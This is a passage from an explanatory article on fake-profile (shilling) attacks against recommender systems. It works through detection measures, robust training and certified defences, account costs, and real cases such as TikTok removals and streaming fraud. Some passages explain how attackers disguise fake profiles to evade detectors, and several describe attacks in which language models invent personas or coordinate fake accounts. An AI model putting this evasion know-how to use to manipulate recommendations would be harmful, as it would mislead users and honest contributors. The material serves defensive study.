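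For each fake account, the squared gaps on the well-known novels are 0.04, 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so MeanVar, their average, is 0.09. The absolute gaps on those novels add up to 1.0, and the gap on the new novel is 1.6, so RDMA is (1.0/1,000 + 1.6/5) / 5 ≈ 0.064.

| Account | MeanVar | RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.74 | 0.001 |
| Faye | 0.84 | 0.057 |
| Gus | 1.14 | 0.097 |
| Ivan | 5.34 | 0.026 |
| Each fake | 0.09 | 0.064 |

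The fake profiles are obvious by MeanVar but not by RDMA. The most suspicious account by RDMA belongs to Gus, a real user who disliked the novel. His rating stands out because the fake ratings have pulled the novel's average towards 5.

Operators can also check an account's average similarity to its nearest neighbours, since fake profiles generated the same way tend to be unusually similar to one another. The two fakes here have a similarity of 1, while Ana's similarity to the closest genuine reader is 0.90.

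Operators can also watch items instead of accounts. If a new novel received three ratings in three months and then two 5s in one evening, the change is suspicious even if each profile looks ordinary. A television interview with the author could cause the same jump, but it is less likely to bring in a group of accounts that have also rated the same twenty other books in the same week. Many newer detectors therefore look for accounts that act together.

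### Classifiers trained on known fakes

A supervised classifier learns from accounts already labelled real or fake. According to Sundar and colleagues, early versions combined RDMA with similarity to neighbours and flagged many genuine users with extreme tastes. Researchers then added measures, such as MeanVar, designed to detect particular attacks. These made the classifiers more accurate, but a measure designed for one attack may be useless against another.

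Wang and colleagues tested three supervised detectors in their RecAD benchmark against five attacks, including random and segment profiles, Leg-UP and Tang and colleagues' optimised attack. The best detector, BayesDetector, found about 90% of the fakes with about 90% precision. CoDetector found about 85% with 80% to 84% precision, and DegreeSAD found 63% with 72% precision. Each detector performed about equally well against all five attacks.

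These figures look good partly because fakes were so common. The reported precision and recall imply that about 39% of the test accounts were fake. BayesDetector also flagged 5% to 6% of real users, which would be a serious problem on a platform where almost all users are real.

A fourth detector, SemiSAD, needs only a few labelled fakes. In this benchmark it labelled every account as real, which was correct for about 90% of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a detector, because it can be high even when the detector finds no fakes.

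### Detection without labels

Operators seldom have many profiles already labelled as fake. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) proposed statistical methods that don't need any. The best-known approach of this kind uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. In a table of ratings, those directions mostly reflect differences in taste. Profiles that imitate the average lie close to the centre, unlike those of people with definite tastes.

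With only the four well-known novels, each account's distance from the centre can be calculated directly. Once each book's average is subtracted, Ana is 1.7 points from the centre, Ivan 4.6 and the fakes 0.6. With thousands of items, the software first reduces the data to a few directions, then flags the accounts nearest the centre. The operator has to choose how many to flag, usually without knowing how many fakes there are.

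Mehta reported high accuracy, but PCA relies on fake profiles resembling one another. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) argued that fakes can work without this resemblance. It described an attack that used fakes with little in common against recommenders that group similar profiles. An attacker could easily disguise these fakes from PCA, and they would still work.

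Later tests gave even worse results. In RecAD, a PCA detector found 3% to 6% of the fakes from three learned attacks and none from the random and segment attacks. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested PCA on MovieLens data with 6,040 users. PCA found 53% of random fakes and 75% of bandwagon fakes but none from four learned attacks, and it wrongly flagged about one in six real users.

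### Groups, networks and text

Group detectors treat the data as a network that links accounts through the items they rated. Some look for clusters of accounts with more in common than chance would explain. Others consider an account more suspicious if it rated the same items as other suspicious accounts.

Li and colleagues compared several such methods with two detectors based on language models. There was one fake profile for every 100 genuine users. The table shows the MovieLens results, averaged over the six attacks. Precision is calculated from the other two figures.

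| Detector | Main evidence | Fakes found | Real users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Similarity between profiles | 21% | 16.8% | 1% |
| GAGE | Clusters in the network | 40% | 24.9% | 2% |
| DGA-MFCA | Shared behaviour within groups | 59% | 10.1% | 5% |
| CBS | Suspicion spread through shared items | 95% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Llama-3-70B | Titles and descriptions of items | 93% | 0.7% | 56% |
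| SemanticShield | Titles and descriptions of items | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |

Some detectors failed completely on particular attacks or datasets, which the averages don't show. GAGE found every fake profile from bandwagon attacks in the film data but none from random attacks. In the same data, DGA-MFCA found every fake profile from PoisonRec with no false alarms, but it found none of PoisonRec's fakes in the Amazon clothing data.

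CBS, a 2015 detection method that other researchers call FAP (fraudulent action propagation), has results that vary widely between studies. In RecAD, it found only 18% to 34% of the fakes from three learned attacks. *AlignPoison* (2026), which presents an attack on recommenders that generate their suggestions piece by piece, tested CBS on three data sets. When set to flag 1% of real users, CBS found between 0% and 1.2% of the fakes, no better than picking accounts at random. The studies used different attacks, data and settings, so CBS has no single detection rate.

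SemanticShield first picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or mostly choose unpopular items. It then uses a language model to judge from item titles and descriptions, which older detectors ignore, whether one person would plausibly choose everything in a suspect account's history. This can expose a fake profile because an attack program may combine toddlers' cartoons and war documentaries to help the target, even if the combination looks odd.

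Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B for this step. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by rewarding correct classifications and penalising missed fakes more heavily than false alarms. The smaller model did better, and it also found more than 99% of the fakes in news and clothing data and 97% to 100% of those from two attacks that were not in its training data.

These are the best results in the comparison, but the film test had only about 60 fakes per attack, and a detector with a true recall of about 95% could still find all 60. The detector had also trained on labelled fakes from all six attacks in the main test. Neither of the two unseen attacks uses a language model to choose items that make sense together. RAGAN, which starts from real people's histories, would be a harder test.

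*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) detects fake profiles by combining network links, review text and the time between an account's reviews. The tests used film, book, clothing and Yelp data and included Agent4SR, an attack in which a language model invents a persona and writes matching ratings and reviews. TH-GNN found about 83% of the Agent4SR profiles and flagged 4.4% of real users. Against random attacks, it found about 94% of fake profiles and flagged 3.2% of real users. It did almost as well on the film data, which has no review text, so the network links and timing account for much of its success.

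The paper's overall scores are harder to trust. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.82 for Agent4SR and describes tests in which 0.5% to 5% of accounts were fake. The reported error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.62 if 5% of accounts were fake and about 0.16 if 0.5% were. The published scores would fit a test in which nearly a fifth of accounts were fake. The paper also compares TH-GNN with a detector labelled SemanticShield, but that version measures how far a user's reviews stray from typical ones, so its weaker results are little evidence about Li and colleagues' original.

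### Why most flagged accounts may be real

When fake profiles are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly real users. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector finds 95% of the fakes but also flags 1% of real users. It would catch 950 fakes and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 real users, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

The next table applies published error rates to the same platform, assuming that they would hold there.

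| Detector and test | Fakes caught | Real people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector, Tang and colleagues' attack | 910 | 53,946 | 1.7% |
| TH-GNN, Agent4SR on films | 830 | 43,956 | 1.9% |
| SemanticShield, clothing | 997 | 5,095 | 16% |
| SemanticShield, films | 1,000 | 699 | 59% |

To reach 90% precision while catching 950 fakes, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 real users. An experiment with 6,040 real users is too small to show whether a detector can meet that limit.

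Banning everyone the first detector flags would remove more than ten real people for each fake account. It would also most affect people like Gus and Ivan, whose unusual opinions help a recommender serve others with similar tastes. Automatic bans are reasonable only when the evidence is much stronger than an odd set of ratings.

Human review avoids some of this harm, but checking the 10,940 flagged accounts at five minutes each would take about 912 hours. A second automatic check could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 903 fakes and 100 real people. But two checks based on ratings are likely to be wrong about the same people. Payment records or the devices used to log in would provide more independent evidence.

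A milder response than a ban is to give flagged accounts less weight in training. If they had a tenth of their normal weight, the fakes' combined weight would fall by more than 85%, while real users' would fall by only 0.9%. People flagged by mistake could keep using the service, and the operator could easily reverse the change. The attacker would also learn less than from a ban, which matters against adaptive campaigns such as the one in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. Some recommenders take a similarly cautious approach during training, without deciding which accounts are fake.

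Operators can also improve precision by first finding suspicious items, then checking only the accounts that rated them. Suppose an item suddenly gains 200 ratings and half of them are fake. A detector that again catches 95% of fake profiles and wrongly flags 1% of real ones would flag 95 fakes and one real user. In practice, the false-alarm rate would probably be higher, because real fans also gave the item top ratings and may have done so at the same time. Precision would still be much better than if the detector searched every account.

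### Looking normal and having influence

Once attackers know which signals a detector uses, they can change their profiles to avoid it. Wang and colleagues describe this in their survey of poisoning attacks: attacks that followed a fixed recipe became easy to detect once defenders recognised the pattern, so researchers developed more flexible ones. Sundar and colleagues list several simple disguises: adding random noise to the ratings, choosing filler items only from the popular ones, or rating the target one point below the maximum.

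Disguising fake profiles often reduces their influence. The two fakes aimed at Ana had a similarity of 0.95 to her and raised her predicted rating for the new novel from 1.82 to 4.40. If the author disguises them by giving the novel a 4 instead of a 5, the prediction rises only to 3.60.

If the attacker keeps the 5 but moves each of the other four ratings up or down by a point, to 5, 3, 3 and 2, MeanVar rises from 0.09 to 0.79. This is slightly higher than Ana's own score, so the account no longer stands out. But its similarity to Ana falls to 0.73, below Gus's 0.80, so neither fake becomes one of her two nearest neighbours and the attack leaves her predicted rating unchanged at 1.82.

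An attacker who knows what real people like gives up much less by looking normal. A copy of Ana's ratings would have a similarity of 1 to her and a MeanVar of 0.74, which is normal for a real person. This is why Aiolli and colleagues' simple checks missed most of the profiles copied from real users. Feedback from the recommender may also help attackers, as in the agentic group attack.

An attacker still can't hide everything, because enough accounts have to favour the target to change its position, and the operator can compare those accounts. Spreading their activity over several months makes the attack less conspicuous, but it also gives genuine users time to rate the item and outweigh the fakes. A detector that forces attackers to work slowly or use more accounts can be useful even if it misses some fake profiles.

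### How far to trust tests with invented fakes

In most of these experiments, researchers add fake profiles to a public data set and treat all the existing profiles as genuine. Sundar and colleagues note that recommender data sets rarely include reliable labels. The original data may already contain undetected fakes, especially in shop reviews. If a detector flags one of these, the experiment counts the correct detection as a false alarm.

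Fake profiles invented by researchers may also be easier to detect than those made by real attackers. One program usually generates all the profiles for a test, so a supervised detector can learn the patterns that program produces instead of patterns common to real attacks. Timing is a particular problem because the researchers have to decide when each fake account acts. If they add the accounts in bursts, a detector that looks for bursts will do well, whether or not real attackers behave that way.

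In other respects, the tests are harder than an operator's task, because researchers usually have only ratings, clicks and perhaps reviews. An operator may also know that 40 accounts share a device, a payment card or a block of internet addresses. Results from public data could therefore underestimate what a well-equipped platform can detect.

Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If a detector misses nearly all the profiles from a published attack, it is not enough on its own against that attack. A recall of 99% on familiar fakes is much weaker evidence that it would catch a new campaign by attackers who can see which of their accounts are removed. SemanticShield's results on unseen attacks are therefore better evidence than its perfect score on familiar ones, although two attacks are a small sample.

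Operators have trouble measuring recall on their own platforms too. In the example with a million accounts, the detector misses 50 fakes among 989,060 unflagged accounts, or about one in 20,000. Staff who carefully checked a random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would probably find none, even if the detector had missed three times as many. An operator could add test accounts and count how many the detector catches, but those would again be invented fakes.

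## Can a recommender be designed to limit what fake profiles can do?

Detection fails when fake profiles look ordinary enough. An operator can instead limit how much any small group of accounts can change the recommendations, without deciding which accounts are fake. These limits also apply to honest accounts, so they disadvantage people with new or unusual opinions.

### Reducing the pull of extreme ratings

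Matrix factorization usually minimises squared error, so a prediction that is four points off counts sixteen times as much as one that is one point off. Fake ratings that differ greatly from the predictions can therefore dominate the training, as Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*. Their method, Robust Discrete Matrix Completion (RDMC), replaces the squared error with a function that gives large errors less weight. It also restricts predictions to values on the rating scale, such as whole stars.

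Suppose six readers give a novel 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 stars, and the system must predict one rating for everybody. The average minimises squared error. The median, or middle rating, minimises absolute error, one of the simplest robust alternatives to squared error. The table shows the average and the median after an attacker adds fake five-star ratings.

| Fake ratings | Prediction with squared error | Prediction with absolute error |
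|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 5 |

Fake profiles have little effect on the median until they outnumber the real readers, and then the median does worse than the average. A full factorization model also uses the accounts' other ratings, but it is still vulnerable on items that few people have rated.

Archimbaud and colleagues added nuke attacks to the small MovieLens data set and reported that RDMC was robust to them. However, they kept only the 939 films with at least 20 ratings, which excluded the films that are easiest to attack.

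They chose this approach over deleting suspicious ratings partly because standard outlier tests can discard a whole category, such as every one-star rating. They also cite research in which removing fraudulent reviews before training had lasting negative effects. But a robust method can also reduce the influence of honest users. If the three five-star ratings in the table came from real admirers of the novel, they would have just as little effect on the median.

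### Training against small disturbances

Adversarial training prepares a recommender for an attack by simulating its effect on the model. Instead of inventing fake profiles, the most common version disturbs the user and item vectors directly, since a poisoning attack works by changing these vectors. The training program minimises

*L*(θ) + λ*L*(θ + Δ)

*L* is the ordinary training error, θ is the set of vectors, and λ is the weight of the second term. Δ is the disturbance, of size at most ε, that increases the error most. At each step, the program finds this disturbance and then adjusts the vectors to predict well both with and without it.

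In a simple model, each user and each item has one number. Ana's number is 1, and she prefers a film numbered 1.0 to one numbered 0.9. A disturbance that can move each film's number by 0.1 can reverse their order. Adversarial training is meant to widen the gap between them. If the gap grows to 0.3, an attack that raises the second film's number by 0.15 no longer puts it first.

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) adapted the size of the disturbance to each user, allowing larger ones for users with longer vectors. Their method, PamaCF, reduced the average success of attacks by 44.92% compared with the best earlier defence. For example, a reduction of this size would take an attack from reaching 10% of users to about 5.5%. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) also argues against a uniform disturbance,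 because one small enough for most users gives too little protection to the most vulnerable.

PamaCF also improved ordinary recommendations by an average of 13.84% over the unprotected model. This is surprising because adversarial training often makes image-recognition systems less accurate on normal images. To explain the gain, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified recommender with a single item, adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of passes through the data. This result leaves open whether ordinary training would catch up if it ran longer. The gain may not apply to every robust method, since *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) describes robust models as having difficulty combining protection with good general performance.

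Unlike many detectors, adversarial training needs no examples of known attacks. But it prepares the model only for disturbances up to a chosen size, which an attack on a rarely rated item may exceed. It also doesn't guarantee protection against a new attack.

### A vote among many recommenders

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, set out to provide such a guarantee. PORE turns any existing recommendation algorithm into a group of recommenders that vote:

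1. Choose a random sample of users, such as 200 out of 943.
2. Train a recommender on that sample alone, and have it name one item for each user in the sample.
3. Repeat this many times. Jia and colleagues usually trained 100,000 recommenders.
4. Give each user the ten items that received the most votes.

A fake profile can influence only the recommenders whose samples include it. In the small MovieLens data set, a sample of 200 users has about a 79% chance of including no fake profiles when an attacker adds one, a 30% chance when the attacker adds five and a 9% chance when the attacker adds ten.

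Suppose 1,000 of the recommenders have Ana in their samples, and her list has room for three novels. Before an attack, *Neuromancer* gets 400 votes, *Foundation* 250 and *Kindred* 150, while the other 200 are spread across so many titles that none is a contender. One fake account then enters about a fifth of the samples. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of all 200 affected recommenders, and the three novels keep 320, 200 and 120.

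The attacker can easily push out *Kindred* by giving another title more than 120 votes. To push out *Foundation* as well, two other titles would each need more than 200 votes, which is more than the attacker can supply. At least two of the three novels therefore stay on Ana's list, whatever the fake profile contains. With five fake accounts, the attacker would control about 700 votes and *Neuromancer* would keep only about 120, so the attacker could replace all three.

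PORE's theorem extends this reasoning to any list length and any number of fake profiles. It assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and every genuine rating, and can use each fake profile to rate the entire catalogue. The proof relies on an estimate of how the recommenders would vote without an attack. This estimate could be wrong because the operator trains only some of the possible recommenders, but Jia and colleagues limited the chance of error to 0.1% across all users.

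They express the result as certified precision. A value of 0.3 for a list of ten means that, on average, the user likes at least three of the items, even under the worst possible attack. The theorem also implies that the guarantee disappears for every user at a certain number of fake users, which the table gives for lists of ten.

| Data set | Users in each sample | Fake users at which nothing is guaranteed | Share of genuine users |
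|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | 200 | 11 | 1.2% |
| MovieLens, 943 users | 300 | 7 | 0.7% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 500 | 28 | 0.5% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 1,000 | 14 | 0.2% |

These figures assume that every vote for a user goes to the same item. Real votes are more divided, so most users would lose their guarantee with fewer fake accounts. In the larger data set, PORE might still weaken an attack of the usual size (1% of users, or about 60 accounts), but it offers no guarantee against an attack that size at these settings.

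Smaller samples make the guarantee hold against more fake users. With 100 users per sample, the guarantee for the larger data set would disappear at 147 fake users instead of 28, but each recommender would learn from less than 2% of the users. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that very small samples make recommendations less accurate.

PORE lost little accuracy at moderate sample sizes. Jia and colleagues compared it with ordinary recommenders using samples of 300 and 1,000 users. The share of top-ten recommendations that users liked changed by less than one percentage point in three of four tests and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% in the other. But the guarantee is weaker at these sample sizes than at the 200 and 500 used for most of the certified results.

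PORE's main limitation is that it protects a list as a whole. In the example with Ana, one fake account could still put the novel it promotes in third place. That would be enough for an author who wants to sell the novel, even though two of the three original recommendations survived. To rule this out, PORE would have to guarantee every place on the list. With samples of 200 from the small MovieLens set, the theorem can guarantee at most eight places out of ten, even against only one fake user. Jia and colleagues leave to future work any guarantee that particular items can't be promoted.

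The proof also assumes that the initial ratings include none from fake profiles. If some are already there, the operator can only guarantee that adding more will not change the recommendation list much.

Later work has extended certified guarantees to other kinds of manipulation. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) concerns attacks that add fake points to a network. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) deals with sellers who use misleading packaging to promote new items that have no ratings. In its main test, the strongest attack raised an item's score by 5.4 points, 81% less than without the defence. The method guaranteed that no change to the packaging could raise the score by more than 7.5 points on average, but this guarantee does not cover fake users.

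### How much can a given share of fakes distort?

PORE changes how recommenders are trained and combined to limit the damage from fake profiles. Yan and Van Roy found that a class of algorithms they call linear has a natural limit on this damage, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), an earlier version of *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*.

Such an algorithm estimates how common each possible set of tastes is. If 10% of the profiles are fake, its estimate is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the estimate it would have made from the real profiles alone and 10% on the estimate it would have made from the fakes alone. It doesn't have to identify the fake profiles. Each time Ana rates something, the algorithm gives more weight to the sets of tastes that predicted her rating well.

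Suppose each of Ana's ratings has a probability of 80% under the real profiles and 50% under the fakes, and the fakes start with a weight of 10%. After ten ratings, the odds in favour of the fakes have fallen from 1/9 to 1/9 × (0.5/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, so their weight is about 0.1%.

From this idea, Yan and Van Roy derived a limit on the typical change in predictions, with ratings measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

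typical change ≤ √[ (1 / 2*n*) × ln(1 / (1 − *r*)) ]

Here *r* is the share of profiles that are fake, *n* is the number of products the user has rated, and ln is the natural logarithm. The typical change is a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large changes. The table converts the limit to stars on a five-star scale.

| Share of profiles that are fake | After 22 ratings | After 100 ratings |
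|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 stars | 0.03 stars |
| 10% | 0.20 stars | 0.09 stars |
| 50% | 0.50 stars | 0.24 stars |

A system that predicts only "like" or "dislike" and is right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time, on average, over a user's first 22 ratings if 10% of its profiles were fake. This limit holds even if the attackers work together and know every honest rating. It assumes that the user's tastes follow the pattern the algorithm would have learned from honest users, so it may not hold for someone with very unusual tastes.

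Nearest-neighbour methods have no such general limit. Yan and Van Roy give an example in which half of all profiles are fake. Each fake copies all the ratings in a real profile and adds false ratings for products the real profile left unrated. The fakes match a user as well as their originals do, no matter how many products the user rates, and the distortion stays at about 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale. Under a linear algorithm, the limit would drop below that level once the user had rated seven products.

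They also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films, using 4,000 real users and up to 4,000 fake ones who promoted half of the films. The linear algorithm and a related one stayed below the limit, while the nearest-neighbour method exceeded it. The nearest-neighbour method was also the least accurate of the three for users with long rating histories, so greater robustness did not mean lower accuracy in this comparison. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system at the time.

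Like PORE's guarantee, this limit offers little protection against someone promoting a single product. A large change to one product almost disappears in an average over 100. With 10% fake profiles, the mathematics would still allow a typical shift of about 0.9 stars for one product, however many others the user had rated. Yan and Van Roy state that their results do not guarantee protection for any particular product.

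### Making accounts earn influence

Paul Resnick, one of the designers of GroupLens, later worked on a system in which accounts gain influence only by improving predictions. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami compare it to a prediction market, where traders profit by moving a price in the right direction.

Their influence limiter keeps a separate record for each person who receives recommendations, or for each group that receives the same ones. When an account rates a book, the system records how much the rating changes the prediction for Ana. If Ana later rates the book, the system calculates whether the change made the prediction better or worse. An account's next rating can do no more harm than a small starting allowance plus the good the account has done so far, minus any harm.

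The operator sets the starting allowance at *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts to guard against and *c* is the most damage they may do together. If *n* is 100 and *c* is 1, each account starts with 0.01. The system predicts how likely Ana is to enjoy a book and measures damage as the increase in squared error.

A new account recommends a book that the system gives a 0.5 chance of pleasing Ana. If she dislikes it, the correct value is 0, and the squared error is 0.25 without the account's influence. The account has an allowance of 0.01 to add to this error, so it can raise the prediction only to √0.26 ≈ 0.51. Ana enjoys the book, so the correct value is 1. The squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.24, and the account's allowance grows to about 0.02. The table continues the example with more books that Ana enjoys, each with a starting prediction of 0.5.

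| Book | Allowance before the recommendation | Prediction after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

After six good recommendations, the allowance is 0.41. The account's owner then promotes a bad book, which raises the prediction to 0.81. Ana reads the book and dislikes it, and the allowance drops to zero. The bad recommendation did 0.41 of damage and the earlier ones did 0.40 of good, so the net damage is 0.01, the allowance the account started with. A hundred such accounts could do at most 1 of net damage in total.

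Copying other people's opinions does not help an attacker, because a rating earns credit only if it improves on the existing prediction. If another reader has already raised the prediction for a good book close to 1, a fake account gains almost nothing by praising it too.

This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers at first. The account in the table gave Ana good advice from the start, but the system almost ignored its first few recommendations. The allowance roughly doubles with each good recommendation, so the delay grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*. If the system guarded against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, an account would need about seven more good recommendations to reach full influence.

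Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard a similar amount of honest information, because some fake accounts will look well informed by luck. If 1,024 accounts guess at random whether Ana will like each of ten books, on average one will get all ten right. The more accounts an attacker can create, the longer the system has to wait before it can rely on any account's ratings. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no useful recommender can be protected in this way.

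The guarantee also has practical limits. It covers only the immediate effect of a rating, not its influence on later predictions. It works only if Ana eventually rates the same books, which rarely happens in a shop with a large catalogue, though grouping similar customers would provide more evidence. An attacker can also profit without doing net damage to predictions, because six small improvements may offset the one bad recommendation that sells the attacker's book.

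### The same limit for everyone

Tournesol, an open project that recommends YouTube videos, asks volunteers which of two videos should be recommended more. When it combines their judgements, it limits how far each contributor can move a video's score, however extreme their opinion is.

It does this with a modified median. Let *x* stand for each contributor's score for a video, with 0 as neutral. The combined score is the *z* that minimises

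(*K* / 2) × *z*² + the sum of |*z* − *x*| over all contributors

The first part pulls the score towards 0, and each contributor pulls it towards their own opinion with the same force. Adding one contributor can move the result by at most 1/*K*. If *K* is 10 and three people give a new video a score of 8, the combined score is 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 8. If thirty people give it an 8, the combined score is 3.

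Three accounts therefore have very little influence, whether they are fake or belong to honest experts. A good video about an obscure subject may stay near neutral because few people are qualified to judge it.

The limit applies to each account, so someone with 30 accounts has 30 times as much influence. Tournesol therefore gives more weight to contributors with evidence of trustworthiness, such as an email address from a recognised institution or endorsements from other trusted contributors. This makes fake accounts less useful but also favours people with the right affiliations and contacts.

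### Raising the price of an account

Limits on influence and the cost of creating accounts reinforce each other. If an attacker needs 30 accounts to raise a video's score by 3 points and each account costs $3, the attack costs $90. Doubling either the number of accounts needed or the price per account doubles the total.

Traupman, writing about reputation systems, describes requiring new users to pass a CAPTCHA or have their computers perform a time-consuming calculation. This hardly affects someone who opens one account, but it slows down a program that tries to open hundreds. Other checks cost attackers more and exclude more honest people:

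| Requirement | Cost to an attacker | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA or calculation | Low, especially if software can solve the puzzles | People with impaired vision or slow devices |
| Phone number | About $3 a month for a cheap prepaid plan | People who share a phone or need to stay anonymous |
| Credit card | Depends on how easily the attacker can obtain cards | People without a card, including most children |
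| Proof of purchase | Up to the full price of the item | People who borrowed the item, received it as a gift or bought it elsewhere |

Yan and Van Roy thought credit card checks might work in some cases, but would intrude on privacy and drive people away from services like YouTube that do not handle payments. They also considered using only purchases as data, since purchases are more likely to be honest, but noted that page views, properly used, could improve the recommendations.

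Requiring proof of purchase may also cost a dishonest seller less than it appears to. Suppose an author sells an e-book for $10 and the shop keeps $3. When the author buys a copy through a fake account, they get $7 back, so each confirmed five-star rating costs them $3. A rival who wants to give the book one star has to pay the full $10. The requirement is therefore better at preventing nuke attacks than self-promotion by authors.

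An influence limit is usually fairer to newcomers than a phone check, which excludes some people completely. The limit lets new users take part, and although their ratings have no effect at first, they can eventually earn influence. It can still hurt new items, which need attention soon after release. For example, a limit that stops ten new accounts from getting an unknown novel recommended also stops ten real readers who have just joined and love the book.

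An operator could reduce this problem by asking a random sample of established users to try new items. Attackers could not choose which items their accounts received, as with population sample filtering on Community Notes. Each honest rating would also make later fake ratings less effective. But some people would have to spend time on items they might not like, and the sample might include few readers of a specialised book.

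## What is known about manipulation of real platforms?

In most experiments, researchers know which profiles are fake and can see exactly how the recommendations change. On a real platform, outsiders usually see only part of this. A report that bots promoted a song, for example, could support any of three claims:

1. Someone produced fake activity, such as reviews, plays or likes that did not come from ordinary users.
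2. The fake activity changed what the recommender showed to real people.
3. The changed recommendations altered what those people bought, played, believed or voted for.

Attempts at manipulation are the easiest to document because platforms can count the fake accounts they catch. Showing that the fake accounts changed recommendations requires comparing what people were recommended with what they would have been recommended without those accounts. To show that the changed recommendations affected people, researchers have to compare those who saw them with similar people who did not.

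| Case | Fake activity | Changed recommendations | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' fake visits to YouTube, Yelp and other sites | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Fake accounts removed by TikTok | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Streaming fraud for royalties | Yes | Not measured, and seldom the aim | Not measured |
| Suspected spam reviews on Yelp and Amazon | Probably | Slightly, in rebuilt recommenders | Not measured |
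| TikTok and Romania's 2024 election | Yes | Alleged, under investigation | Unknown |
| Altered predictions on MovieLens | None needed | Yes, by the researchers | Yes, for ratings |

The clearest evidence for the second claim comes from researchers who attacked live services. Yang and colleagues used fake visits to put videos into YouTube's lists, and Xing and colleagues used forged views to change what volunteers saw there. Both studies are old, and neither measured sales. Other work provides weaker evidence because the crawling study ran its attacks on stored data and the reports of mass blocking on Twitter included no measurements.

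### Counting removed accounts

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day, according to *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. Not all of these accounts are bots, because people run some of them.

The figure is good evidence that people create fake accounts on a huge scale, but it doesn't measure how well TikTok stops them, because a platform knows only how many accounts it removed. Suppose spammers open 50 million accounts in one quarter and a platform removes 46 million. If they open 100 million in the next quarter and it removes 86 million, removals nearly double, but the number it misses rises from 4 million to 14 million.

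The total also doesn't show when the removals happened. An account the platform deletes at sign-up never affects recommendations, but one that survives for a month may already have promoted its target, and its likes may continue to influence the model until the operator retrains it without them.

Accounts also differ in importance. Antipov describes a network from Kazakhstan that TikTok reported, in which six accounts had almost 493,000 followers. Its operators used already popular pages to criticize US foreign policy. Removing those six accounts may have mattered more than removing a million new ones that nobody followed, but six accounts make no visible difference to a total of 86 million.

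TikTok's reports on such networks list the countries involved, the number of accounts, their followers and their methods. Antipov points out that it is hard to tell from these reports how many people saw the posts before TikTok removed them, or how long the network went unnoticed. The number of views that came from recommendations would be even more useful, because it would show how much the recommender contributed to the posts' reach.

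### Fake plays and stolen royalties

Some people who create fake activity don't care what real users see. Streaming services pay royalties based on play counts, so a fraudster can make money from songs that only bots play.

In September 2024, US prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with large-scale streaming fraud. According to the indictment, he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, had automated accounts play them billions of times and collected more than $10 million in royalties. In one calculation from 2017, he had 1,040 accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in total. At half a cent per play, they would earn about $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million.

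The case strongly supports the first claim but offers little evidence for the second, because Smith's scheme worked best if nobody noticed the songs. Prosecutors said he spread the plays over many songs because a billion plays of one song would look suspicious. At 10,000 songs, 661,440 plays come to about 66 per song. Someone who wanted a song to reach real listeners would concentrate plays on it and use accounts that seemed to share the intended audience's tastes.

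| | Royalty theft | Recommender manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | Bots are enough | Real listeners |
| Best use of fake plays | A few for each of many songs | Many for one song |
| Who loses | Artists paid from the same pool of royalties | Listeners, and artists whose songs lose their places |
| Main remedy | Refuse to pay for suspicious plays | Leave suspicious plays out of training |

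Streaming fraud and attacks on recommenders both need accounts that pass for human, and both add false plays to the data a recommender learns from. If a fraudster's accounts also play hits to look normal, the recommender may link those hits to the fraudster's songs and suggest the songs to real people. This can happen even when the service refuses to pay for suspicious plays, if it still trains on them.

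In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service Deezer put fully AI-generated tracks at 1% to 3% of its streams and said that up to 85% of those tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Together, these figures suggest that fraudulent streams of these tracks made up at most about 0.9% to 2.6% of all streams on Deezer, though this estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

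Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, which should prevent fake plays from promoting them there. Excluding them doesn't address fake plays of songs by human musicians, which the figures don't cover.

### Suspected spam on Yelp and Amazon

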